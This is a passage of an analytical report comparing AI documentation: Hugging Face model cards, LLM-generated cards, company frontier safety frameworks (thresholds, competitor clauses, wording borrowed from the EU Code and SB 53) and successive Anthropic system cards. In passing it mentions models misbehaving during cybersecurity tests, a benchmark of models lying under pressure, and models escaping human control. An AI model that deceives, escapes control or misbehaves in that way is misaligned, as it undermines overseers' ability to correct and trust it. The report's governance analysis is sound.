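Although many cards start from the same forms, their section headings vary widely. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) counted 947 different section names across 100 Hugging Face cards and the documents for five leading models (Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Llama 4, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5). Information about usage appeared under 97 names, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and licences under eight.

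Some of that variety is probably trivial, since "Use", "Uses" and "Usage" would count as three names. The five company documents are also far longer than most cards and may account for many of the 947. A good deal of real variety remains, but this is compatible with heavy use of templates because several templates are in circulation. Mitchell and colleagues' original proposal has a section called "Intended Use". The training program's card has "Intended uses & limitations", and the other default form has "Uses", with "Direct Use" below it. A developer who leaves the last two forms unedited produces cards with different headings but the same placeholder under each.

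People can also rename a heading without adding anything to the section. Mamirov and colleagues rated the content of the 100 cards as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, its computing requirements and its evaluation metrics. Around 65% addressed safety evaluation and 60% addressed bias and fairness, but often only superficially.

For *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) examined 132 documents: 50 Hugging Face cards, 24 cards from the code-sharing site GitHub, 28 from companies, and 30 GitHub documents that didn't mention model cards. They turned the original model card proposal into 22 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a document explains when not to use the model. For 18 of the 22 questions, fewer than half the documents had the information. About a third discussed ethics or bias, and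 fewer than one in ten described a process for dealing with ethical problems or gave any measurements.

These questions only test whether information is present. The researchers first tried to judge how well each topic was covered, but their raters disagreed too much. A card can therefore get a "yes" for either a generic statement or a specific one. One company card addressed ethical risk only by saying that the developers had left demographic data out of the model, which would fit a great many models. Nvidia's card for a program that detects people in images gave limits specific to that program, warning that it may fail on objects that are smaller than 10 by 10 pixels or more than 20% hidden.

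A model card may contain little detail because it relies on a linked paper, rather than because its writer neglected it. In Bhat and colleagues' sample, 44% of the Hugging Face cards simply described the model as an implementation of a particular academic paper and linked to it. The details may well be in the paper, which a comparison of cards doesn't cover.

Scoring model cards strictly against a template makes sense for measuring compliance, but it would mark down a thorough author who preferred another layout. For *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025), four people checked 500 models' cards against the 39 elements of Hugging Face's template. They gave only partial credit when information was in a different section from the one the template specifies.

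### Cards written by language models

The programs that generate the default cards only fill in a form, whereas a language model can write the whole card in fluent sentences, which makes standard text much harder to recognise.

*Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that finds relevant passages in a model's paper and code documentation and has a language model answer 31 questions from them. While collecting 4,829 human-written cards for comparison, the researchers noticed that some were "minimally modified copies of existing ones". For their test set, they chose cards that Hugging Face's staff had rewritten. These cards contain the staff's own disclaimers, which recur because one team wrote cards for many different models.

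Human judges then scored 50 sets of cards. For completeness, the human-written cards averaged 1.92 and those by Claude 3 Opus, the best of the seven language models tested, averaged 7.28. For accuracy, the human-written cards averaged 6.66 and Claude 3 Opus's averaged 6.56, while the weaker language models did much worse. The generated cards were typically more than 4,000 words long. Liu and colleagues worried that relying on such a system would make cards more uniform and discourage developers from raising issues that their papers hadn't covered.

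*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) tested newer models on 48 long, popular cards. In the first experiment, a version of Google's Gemini sorted the contents of each card into a standard template, with instructions to add nothing. It kept a median of 93.8% of the pieces of information, but added or misinterpreted something in 147 of 1,440 subsections (10.2%).

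In 15 of the 48 cards, the model invented or altered content in the section on intended users, usually by giving a longer list of users than the original had, such as "researchers, developers, businesses, and educators". In ten cards, it copied the template's own description of the ethics section into the card. A plagiarism checker would find the same passage in all ten, although no developer had copied another's card and none of the original cards had contained it.

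In the second experiment, a newer Gemini model wrote cards from scratch, using each model's files and papers. A panel of language models judged 26 of the 48 cards (54%) correct throughout, and the rest had one to three faulty sections each. Most errors were mismatches with the cited source, such as a wrong dataset size.

The generated cards had an average embedding similarity of 0.9 to the human-written ones. Toma and colleagues used the reorganised versions for this comparison, so both cards in each pair followed the same template and described the same model, which makes a high score less surprising. Some of the highest-scoring sections were empty or nearly empty in both cards. Sections that needed judgement, such as caveats and recommendations, averaged between 0.76 and 0.80. Comparing each generated card with the card of an unrelated model would show how much of the 0.9 comes from the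 template and the general subject.

Automatic drafting makes copying harder to detect. Two developers who have never seen each other's cards can end up with the same stock sentences because they used the same language model. Someone who copies a card can also ask a language model to reword it, which leaves few matching shingles.

Shared mistakes are also weaker evidence of copying when language models draft the cards. The generated card for OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper listed 80 audio input channels, as in the published paper, but the configuration file for that version has 128. Two people who gave the same files to the same language model could easily both publish the wrong number. A researcher could test this explanation for a suspicious match by having the model draft several cards from the same sources and checking whether the shared passage appears again.

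### The leading companies' reports

These collections contain little of what the leading companies write about their most capable models. Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their flagship models for download on Hugging Face, and they publish the reports on those models on their own websites. These reports are also much longer. The card for Claude Fable 5 had 319 pages, while the median Hugging Face card would fit on one.

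The studies that include large companies mostly measure how much the documentation covers. Company cards ranked first on 11 of Bhat and colleagues' 22 questions, though that sample dates from 2022. Mamirov and colleagues had language models score public documentation for 50 AI models, and xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reached about 80% while most providers fell below 60%. A report could get full marks on such a test even if the company had copied half of it from the previous release's report.

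Abandoned placeholders, the most useful sign of boilerplate on Hugging Face, are also unlikely to help identify it in companies' safety documents. A company with lawyers and communications staff will rarely publish "More information needed" under a heading about safety. Its standard text will be in complete sentences, which someone has to read to tell whether they contain anything specific.

The Hugging Face studies also tend to exclude comparisons between one release and the next, the kind that matters most for these companies. At one stage of their selection, Toma and colleagues cut 176 suitable cards for base models to 61 by keeping one per organisation, because cards from the same organisation often share a structure and style. They gave Meta's cards for Llama 2 and Llama 3 as an example.

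## Company safety frameworks read side by side

So few companies have published safety frameworks that one person can read them all. METR has done this several times for *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The December 2025 edition sorts extracts from twelve frameworks under nine headings, so readers can see how often companies make similar promises. The extracts also help readers trace where particular sentences came from.

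### Nine common elements

| Element | Companies with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | |
| Accountability | 12 | |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
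| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Full elicitation during evaluations | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's controls. Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model during tests, so that the company doesn't underestimate its abilities.

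Six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) include all nine elements in their frameworks, while Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, includes four. All twelve companies promise safeguards, some kind of oversight and a way of updating the policy, and most companies could make these promises without changing their plans. Fewer commit to testing a model's full capabilities or say when they would stop work on it.

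The counts partly reflect how METR made the list. The first edition, in August 2024, covered only three policies, so a company that later took a different approach was likely to score lower. Cohere's framework deals with malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outcomes and insecure code, and METR lists no biological weapons threat for it. METR also stresses that each policy is distinct. Cohere and NVIDIA give more weight to risks in particular areas of use, and xAI and Magic, a startup that builds coding models, rely more than most on benchmark scores.

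Counting elements also gives vague ones the same credit as precise ones. G42's promise of "strict, proactive measures" and OpenAI's threshold with its baseline year both count as capability thresholds. The 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* capture more of this difference. In an update on risk management, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that many frameworks also don't explicitly connect a model's capabilities to their possible real-world effects.

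### One threshold in nine wordings

All nine companies with capability thresholds have some test for biological weapons. Where a company has several levels of risk, this table gives the lowest one that covers people without expert training. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Company | Whom the model helps | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | Significant help to create or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them |
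| OpenAI | "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | Meaningful help to create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools of 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | "low to medium resourced actors" | Extra "expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI |
| Magic | "a non-expert malicious actor" | The ability to make "a viable pandemic agent" |
| Meta | "low and moderate skill actors" | The spread of known "medium-impact" biological and chemical weapons |
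| G42 | "an individual with only introductory biology experience" | Help to develop a biological weapon, through detailed advice or automation |
| Microsoft | A "medium-skilled" person, such as one with a science education | Meaningful help to develop and deliver a known CBRN threat |
| Amazon | "a non-subject matter expert" | The ability to "reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon", beyond what public research and tools allow |
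| xAI (August 2025) | No one in particular | The model answers at least 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions |

Eight of the nine frameworks describe much the same danger, that a model might let someone with limited training do things that normally take an expert, but they share very little wording.

The thresholds could still lead to different decisions about the same model. Suppose a model helps a novice make a dangerous agent but doesn't help spread it. That model would probably cross OpenAI's threshold, which is about creating a threat, but might not cross Amazon's, which requires both production and deployment. The baselines differ too. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, while Amazon compares its models with whatever research and tools are publicly available, so Amazon's threshold gets harder to reach as public tools improve.

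xAI's threshold measures something else. It tests how often the model answers questions that it should refuse, so a model with a great deal of dangerous knowledge would pass if it refused reliably. A company might reasonably care more about refusals than knowledge when it controls access to the model, but refusals offer little protection if someone steals the weights and trains them away. METR counts both kinds of test as capability thresholds, so the same entry in its table can stand for quite different commitments.

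### METR's example drafts

METR's example documents are an obvious place to look for a common source, because anyone may copy them. The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* dates from April 2025 and is available in English, French and Chinese. It follows the third draft of the EU Code of Practice and has sample text for the Code's four main risks: cyber offence, CBRN weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For CBRN weapons, for example, it has a threshold, two scenarios, a list of tests and a set of safeguards. Notes in square brackets mark where a company should add its own material.

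On 13 August 2025, METR issued a new version of its example policy to match the final Code. METR revised it again on 18 November to cover California's SB 53 and added a key showing which text came from EU law, which from SB 53 and which from neither. In the November version, METR warns that it doesn't consider the example state-of-the-art or think that it reduces risks to acceptable levels.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is for developers whose models are well behind the leading ones. It resembles a form, with blanks for benchmark scores and the committee that approves changes. Some of its sample commitments are demanding. A company that adopted them would halt further development if it couldn't confirm within four weeks of starting its evaluations that its security was adequate, and it would pay for an outside audit every year.

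No published study seems to have checked whether companies use these drafts. One way to check is to search company frameworks for METR's more unusual choices, such as a new round of tests at every doubling of effective computing power, a cyber threshold based on tasks that take a human expert eight hours, or "thousands of hours" of attempts to break the safeguards. None of these appears in OpenAI's framework of May 2026 or xAI's of June 2026.

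Both companies' documents overlap with METR's drafts in places, but mostly where all of them follow the EU Code. OpenAI promises to consider every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models, with three exceptions. METR's November draft has nearly the same three exceptions to its six-monthly risk assessment, including one for a company that will release a more capable model in less than a month. This similarity isn't enough to show that OpenAI used METR's template, because both texts follow the Code here.

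It is easier to show that METR borrowed from companies. Magic's policy of July 2024 describes "a dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective compute scaling", and METR's April 2025 draft has the same phrase with "(~2×)" added. Amazon's framework of February 2025 has "expert-level, interactive instruction", which becomes "expert-level, interactive guidance" in METR's draft. This is unsurprising, because METR names its own comparison of company policies as a source. If another company publishes these phrases, they could therefore have come from METR or from the original framework.

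### Shared advisers

Acknowledgements give a few clues about who advised whom. OpenAI names the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, among the bodies whose feedback it may use in assessing risks. Several of the companies in METR's comparison belong to the Forum, including Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) cites a June 2025 Forum report on risk categories and thresholds. Members can therefore use the Forum to agree on the same categories, but none of this links it to a particular sentence in their frameworks.

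People can also carry ideas between organisations. One of Williams's co-authors, Markus Anderljung of GovAI, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU Code.

Companies can also remove acknowledgements. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how companies change their frameworks, compared two copies of xAI's August 2025 framework with the same date. xAI had replaced the file within two days, and its only change was to remove "AISI", the initials of the UK's AI Security Institute, from the list of organisations that helped identify topics for its biological-weapons filter. Anyone looking for advisers that companies share would need a saved copy of the first version.

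### Wording from SB 53 and the EU Code

The law is a much better documented source of shared text. When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it said its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy would still set out its own view of best practice, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law. Zhu found that the promise in Anthropic's section on updates to publish changes with justifications within 30 days follows SB 53 "almost verbatim". OpenAI makes the same 30-day promise. Both companies also say they will keep a changelog, which SB 53 doesn't require.

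Other parts of Anthropic's compliance framework come from its voluntary policy. According to the framework's changelog, Anthropic revised a threshold for automated AI research in July 2026 to match a change in the Responsible Scaling Policy. The March 2026 version introduced provisional risk levels for harmful manipulation, a category in the EU Code but not in California's definition of catastrophic risk. Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions from the website that hosted them, so outsiders can't check these entries against the texts.

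Moving a commitment into a legal document can make it more binding but less specific. Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy described planned security audits, which the company expected to include tests by well-known outside experts and checks on a sample of controls. Version 3.0 dropped that passage. Zhu found its nearest equivalent in Anthropic's compliance framework, where security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". California law now requires Anthropic to keep this commitment, but many kinds of review would satisfy it.

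OpenAI (2026) describes its Frontier Governance Framework as applying relevant parts of the older Preparedness Framework to legal requirements. Some definitions in the newer document combine wording from the EU Code and SB 53. The definition of loss of control, for example, starts with the Code's phrase about the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and ends with SB 53's list of crimes, "murder, assault, extortion, or theft".

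Small changes to the borrowed wording can matter more than the long passages that match. SB 53 covers the "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", whereas OpenAI's definition mentions "greater than 50 fatalities". OpenAI also includes other risks of "severe harm", which could cover injuries, but the number applies only to deaths. The EU Code describes harmful manipulation as distorting people's "behaviour or beliefs", but OpenAI keeps only behaviour.

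OpenAI also departs from the Code on manipulation. Under the Code, companies should define measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk. OpenAI has three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring a released model may work better than testing it beforehand.

Microsoft's February 2026 revision shows that aligning a policy with the law can weaken it. Microsoft had promised to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months, but now promises to do so at least every twelve. The changelog describes this as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". The EU Code requires a company to assess its framework at least once a year, so Microsoft replaced its own stricter promise with the legal minimum.

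Google's and Meta's frameworks seem closer to the Code in substance than in wording. In September 2025, two months after the final Code appeared, Google's framework had a threshold for harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four categories. But Google wrote its own definition, which covers models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior". Meta's April 2026 revision changed the response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The Code also lets a company go ahead once it has judged the remaining risk acceptable, though Meta doesn't use the Code's terms and may have had other reasons for the change.

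### xAI's mixture of sources

xAI's latest framework has the clearest text reuse of any of these documents. In August 2025, xAI promised to set out "quantitative thresholds" for its models. Besides the limit on restricted biology and chemistry questions, it had a limit for honesty. The test was MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. xAI would release a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time.

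In December, xAI kept the phrase "quantitative thresholds" and, as Zhu records, the MASK limit. It removed both from the framework it adopted on 30 June 2026, along with the limit on biology and chemistry questions. Instead, it applies criteria to decide whether "each identified systemic risk and the overall systemic risk are acceptable".

That wording comes from the EU Code, with slight changes. xAI writes "margin of security" where the Code has "safety margin". xAI's steps for analysing a risk also follow the Code's, and so does its list of ways to gather information, which runs from web searches to research on "vulnerable groups".

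Other passages in xAI's framework match OpenAI's, which came out a month earlier. The longest match is 53 identical words in a row on how to judge the risk that remains after safeguards. In xAI's paragraph on governance, 42 of the 52 three-word sequences (81%) also occur in OpenAI's equivalent passage, and most of the rest contain the name of the company or the document. Both texts also have a passage on a model's "use or integrations into" the company's systems, with only the name changed.

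In one of the borrowed sentences, xAI describes reviewing "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". OpenAI has a table of these tiers for most categories, but xAI's framework has none. The simplest explanation is that someone copied the sentence without the tables it refers to. xAI could have worked directly from OpenAI's document, or an adviser could have given both companies the same text.

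xAI's spelling also changes with the source. Passages that follow the EU Code have the British "analysing" and "modelling", while a passage that matches OpenAI's has the American "analyzing".

xAI also took two of its definitions from Google. It describes harmful manipulation in the same 20 words that Google used in September 2025, from "risks of models with high manipulative capabilities" to "large scale harm", and its description of CBRN risk is Google's too. A footnote attributes the terminology to the EU Code, which is correct for xAI's definition of loss of control but not for these two.

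A sentence in OpenAI's framework lists three kinds of evidence for checking test results: expert attempts to break the model's safeguards, consultations with experts, and demanding evaluations by third parties. The matching sentence in xAI's framework is identical for its first 26 words but stops after the first kind of evidence, so xAI commits to less outside scrutiny.

The next part of OpenAI's text also appears in xAI's, but reworded. OpenAI's "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" becomes "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The full passages make the same points in the same order, yet the only three-word shingle they share is "judgment based on". A shingle count would therefore underestimate how much of the passage has a common source.

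Replacing the MASK threshold removed a published limit that outsiders could have checked by running MASK themselves. It didn't necessarily lower xAI's standard, since the old limit would have allowed a model that lied 49% of the time under pressure, and xAI may now use stricter limits internally. The new document contains far more vocabulary borrowed from the EU Code, but the public text lacks the measurable tiers that the Code calls for. xAI may have given the EU's AI Office a more detailed version.

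### The competitor clause

Some of the most similar provisions in the frameworks share hardly any wording. At least six companies allow for the possibility that a competitor's model already poses a similar risk. Of the thirteen organisations with frameworks in October 2025, Williams and colleagues found some form of this provision at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

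Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, had a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency". If a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions, but only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 it widened the exception to cover cases where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, since the extra risk from its models would be small, but it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

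Four more companies published related provisions between 3 and 9 February 2025, just before the summit in France:

- Meta's most severe category applied only if a threat would not occur "without this particular model".
- Google wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.
- Microsoft would consider how much a model added to "currently available tools and information", including models with weights that anyone can download.
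- Amazon would look for dangerous help "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools".

The Meta, Microsoft and Amazon provisions are less direct than Anthropic's. They affect whether a model counts as dangerous, so the company may never have to announce that it is lowering a safeguard. Google removed its sentence in September 2025 but still allows weaker security for a model that is not meaningfully different from public models with weaker protection.

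OpenAI added its version of this clause in April 2025, with more conditions than the others. To lower its safeguards, OpenAI must first confirm "rigorously" that another developer has released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. It must then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. Its safeguards must also stay more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim. Not counting phrases that run across two sentences, the only three-word phrase this clause shares with Anthropic's is "such a scenario".

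The case for such a clause is that a safeguard does little good if the person it stops can use another model instead. The company still pays for the safeguard and may lose customers to a less careful competitor. If it falls behind as a result, that competitor may gain more influence over how the technology develops. Williams and colleagues accept that the argument has intuitive appeal, but they object to using competitors as the baseline. They don't object to measuring added risk in general.

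One criticism of clauses that let a company relax its safeguards in response to another developer's model is that the company would struggle to know when they apply. It would need to measure the other model's capabilities, find out how good that model's safeguards are, and estimate the effect of relaxing its own. Companies find it difficult to measure even their own models' capabilities. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in May 2025, it had not yet established whether the model had crossed the relevant capability threshold.

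A second model without safeguards may also add more risk than the companies assume. An attacker may not know about the competitor's model or may find it hard to use, and two models together may provide help that neither could give alone. The danger of accidents, such as harmful medical advice, grows with the number of users. If two models each had an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one would escape would be nearly 2%.

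The clause could also lower standards across the industry. One careless developer might give all the others grounds to relax their standards, or a series of small changes might add up to a large one. The Frontier Model Forum has warned of "risk creep". OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer limits this but doesn't prevent it. If every company followed the same rule, each could still lower its standards to just above those of the least careful developer.

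In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy gave competitors a larger role. The previous version committed Anthropic to pausing the training of certain models until it had the right security in place, with an exception based on a competitor's progress. In version 3.0, a competitor's progress helps determine whether the commitment to delay applies at all. Anthropic commits to delaying development "as needed" when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. This commitment lasts until Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead". Anthropic publicly described the revision as a move to "more realistic unilateral commitments".

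OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a competitor clause, but its compliance framework does not. European law leaves some room for one. Williams and colleagues read the EU Code as letting a company compare its model with freely downloadable ones when deciding how well to protect its weights, since there is less reason to guard a model if a thief could download a better one. They found it unclear whether the Code allows the same reasoning for safeguards against misuse.

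### The missing overlap figure

No one appears to have published a word-overlap score for these frameworks, either for pairs of companies or for the whole group. The nearest thing is a manual comparison in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which collects extracts from company documents relevant to each safety and security measure in the Code's third draft. Readers can compare the wording of these extracts, but the paper studied only the practices they describe.

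Zhu's public collection now has most of what a researcher would need to calculate a score. It contains 43 framework files from twelve developers, including versions that companies replaced without changing the label, and lists nine related documents, such as the Anthropic and OpenAI compliance frameworks. Each file that Zhu could retrieve comes with a plain-text copy, a record of its source and a digital fingerprint that reveals any later alteration. The collection lacks Anthropic's three withdrawn compliance frameworks, and Naver's 2024 framework exists in English only as a summary page.

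Comparing each company's latest framework would mix documents from very different times. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA have each published only one version, all in or before February 2025. The other seven companies have published new or revised frameworks in 2026, and these might look alike simply because they were written after the EU Code and SB 53.

A fairer test would start with February 2025. Eight of the twelve companies published a framework, or a draft of one, between the 3rd and the 17th of that month, which gives 28 pairs to compare. The EU Code was still in draft and SB 53 had not passed, so the final legal texts can't explain any shared wording, and the companies had little time to copy from one another. Shared wording would instead suggest that they drew on earlier frameworks, the Seoul commitments, drafts of the Code or the same advisers. A researcher could then repeat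 the comparison with the 2026 versions to measure how much the overlap had grown, and how much of that growth remains after excluding shingles that come from the two laws.

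## System cards and usage policies of the leading companies

Companies revise their safety frameworks only occasionally, but they write a new system card for each major model. Anthropic published at least four system cards between June and September 2026. The previous card is the easiest source of text for a new one, so most of the repetition in system cards probably comes from the same company's earlier cards. When different companies' cards are similar, it is often because the companies use the same outside tests.

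### Two Anthropic cards, twelve weeks apart

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is dated 9 June 2026. A card for version 5.1 of both models followed on 1 September. Anthropic announced version 5.2 on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

The June and September cards have the same nine chapters in the same order. Both use CB-1 for a model that can significantly help people with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. They use CB-2 for a model that can substitute for the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon of this kind.

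| Passage | June | September |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment of crowd workers | One standard paragraph | The same paragraph with one word added |
| Definition of CB-1 | One sentence | The same sentence |
| CB-1 risk after safeguards | Low but "still not negligible" | The same words |
| Generalist against specialist biologists, both using the model | Two of three generalist teams beat every specialist team | Specialist teams slightly ahead |
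| CB-2 threshold | Not crossed, but a "much less clear and obvious judgment" than before | Not crossed, "with some uncertainty" |
| Risk from misaligned models | "Very low" | "Low" |

Anthropic's paragraph on crowd workers, who rate and test its models through outside platforms, grew from 65 words in June to 66 in September with the addition of "as". The two versions have a Jaccard similarity of 0.92, measured on three-word shingles. Anthropic says it believes in "fair and ethical compensation" but gives no rate of pay. The paragraph is boilerplate in the strict sense, because most AI companies could print it unchanged.

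Anthropic repeats the definition of CB-1 just as much, but this repetition is useful. If the wording had changed, readers couldn't tell whether the model or the threshold had changed too. Repeated test descriptions are useful for a similar reason. Both cards describe the same RNA sequence design challenge, which compares the model with 57 people from the American biotech labour market, so readers can compare the two scores.

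This only works if the test is the same. Both cards include the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions with images, and their tables of evaluations describe it with the same sentence. But by September Anthropic had updated how it runs the test. Claude Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 under the old method (0.59 to 0.56) and lower under the new one (0.55 to 0.59). Anthropic disclosed the update and doesn't consider the differences meaningful. Without that disclosure, the matching description would have been misleading.

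### When a repeated conclusion needs new evidence

The same test description can be accurate for many models, but a finding that a model is safe enough to release applies only to that model. A company should therefore assess each new model before repeating the finding in its system card.

Anthropic gathered new evidence on novel weapons for its September system card. For the June card, it had paired six biologists, three specialists in the field and three generalists, with experts in using language models, and given each pair 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The generalists' success was the strongest sign in any single evaluation that Mythos 5 might meet the CB-2 threshold. Anthropic repeated the exercise for September with two specialists and three generalists. The specialists did slightly better, although the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' work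 apart. Biology testers who had tried both models rated the new one no higher than the old. These results support the finding that the new model doesn't cross CB-2, but with only five or six teams in each exercise, the order could easily change by chance.

In the June CB-1 passage, Anthropic explained that Mythos 5 gave specific, actionable information that could save even experts substantial time. In the September summary, Anthropic instead argues that Mythos 5.1 should get the same safeguards as earlier models it already treats as having CB-1 capabilities, because the new model is generally more capable. This is reasonable, because if the argument is wrong, the result is an unnecessary safeguard. Further on, Anthropic also reports new test scores for Mythos 5.1 of 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, both above the 0.80 it considers notable.

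Reusing an earlier assessment's reassuring conclusion is riskier than reusing its wording. The card for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic published in July, argues partly that Fable 5 had been assessed as posing very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new concerning alignment properties. This kind of argument can work well for dangerous knowledge, since a model that knows less than a safe model is probably safe too. It works less well for behaviour, because a weaker model may still be more reckless. In August, Anthropic revised its view of alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in which its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. After a revision like this, conclusions that relied on the earlier rating need to be reassessed.

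Anthropic seems aware of the difference. In the June card, it says its finding on automated research "does not rest on a bound inherited from a more capable prior model". In September, it reached the same finding for Mythos 5.1 "for the same reasons" as for Mythos 5, which were that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of Anthropic's progress and that the model wasn't close to replacing its researchers. Both conditions can change within months, so each card needs new measurements. METR's outside testing was consistent with the September finding. Mowshowitz (2026) does not accept this part of the cards. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, his review of the November card, he discusses this threat under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here".

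The sentence about CB-1 risk being "still not negligible" is harder to judge. In both cards it ends by referring readers to "our most recent Risk Report", a longer document covering all of Anthropic's models. In the September card that meant the August report, which didn't exist when Anthropic wrote the June card. The same words could therefore rest on different reasons, and a reader has to open both reports to find out.

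### Omissions, leftovers and corrections

Comparing matching passages does not show what a company has removed. In its June summary of chemical and biological risks, Anthropic acknowledged that a determined and well-resourced state could have "a significant chance" of accessing the model's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing its weights. The equivalent summary in September has no such passage. Anthropic had promised to discuss this risk further in its next Risk Report, so it may have moved the discussion there. Four headings in the June card name the UK's AI Security Institute as a tester, but none in the September card does. Broder's containment measure, calculated on the June card, would show how much of its text was missing from the September card, but someone would still have to read the missing parts to decide whether they mattered.

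Old text can also stay in a system card when it no longer fits. Anthropic's June card described the tested version of Mythos 5 as "without safeguards". An almost identical passage in the September card says Mythos 5.1 "has no safeguards", but that card's opening summary describes the model as having "more permissive safeguards". Both cards also list "Expert red teaming and uplift trials" among the evaluations. An uplift trial measures how much the model helps people with a task. The June card describes two such trials, but the September card doesn't identify any in its list of evaluations or its results from human testers. The phrase may be a leftover, or Anthropic may be using it more loosely.

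Researchers also need to record which copy of a card they used. The June card's opening summary first gave alignment risk as "low", which contradicted the "very low" in the detailed section, and Anthropic corrected the summary on 25 June. Someone who compared the first copy with the September summary would have found "low" in both and could have missed that the company had changed its assessment. An earlier correction standardised the spelling to American English, turning "behaviour" into "behavior", which removed the kind of clue that links OpenAI's framework to the EU Code.

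Companies can avoid this repetition by publishing only what has changed. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.1 had five pages, compared with about 60 for GPT-5. Short updates save time for regular readers like Mowshowitz, who now focuses on "what is new" in each card. But new readers have to combine several documents to get the full picture, and when an update omits a test, it may be unclear whether the company repeated it.

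### Shared tests and shared themes

Different companies' system cards report many of the same tests. A table by the Future of Life Institute compares what eight companies each reported about a leading model from 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all used virology questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Three of the four also used biology questions from the research group FutureHouse.

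The companies used different versions of the same tests, so two system cards could name the same test but report scores that aren't directly comparable. xAI ran the text-only part of SecureBio's virology test, Google used single-choice questions, and Anthropic included images. On FutureHouse's laboratory questions, OpenAI asked for open-ended answers, while Google used multiple choice. The table records no biological or cybersecurity testing for DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which is a much bigger difference than any in wording.

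Beyond the tests, the leading companies' cards differ considerably. Mamirov and colleagues reviewed five and found major differences in scope, depth, structure and emphasis. xAI concentrated on refusals and resistance to attack, while Anthropic covered subjects such as the model's own welfare. The review was short and qualitative, and did not measure how much text the cards shared.

The companies sound more alike when they write about safety in general. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) studied 75 documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, mostly blog-style updates and opinion pieces rather than system cards. They searched each company's website for seven words, including "trust", "harm" and "responsibility", and started from the top 25 results. Two researchers developed labels for what the texts discussed and how, and tested them on small samples. One then labelled the whole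 collection, and all three identified broader patterns.

Researchers found that all three companies describe safety as a responsibility they share with governments and users, but rarely make clear who would answer for actual harm. Google writes that getting AI right "requires a collective effort", and Anthropic writes, "We know we can't do this work alone." Either company could have published either statement, though the two share hardly any words. All three companies also present safety as a process that never finishes.

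Some of these findings follow from the method, because a search for "responsibility", "accountability" and "mitigation" will find documents in which those subjects are prominent. The finding that accountability stays vague is more informative, because the search doesn't explain it, but it still depends heavily on interpretation. De and colleagues don't report how often the two readers agreed, and they acknowledge that their readings can't be generalised. They had no comparison group, such as drug companies or airlines, so the pattern may be typical of large companies in general. They finished collecting documents in July 2025, before the EU's duties for general-purpose models applied.

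### Checking claims against evidence

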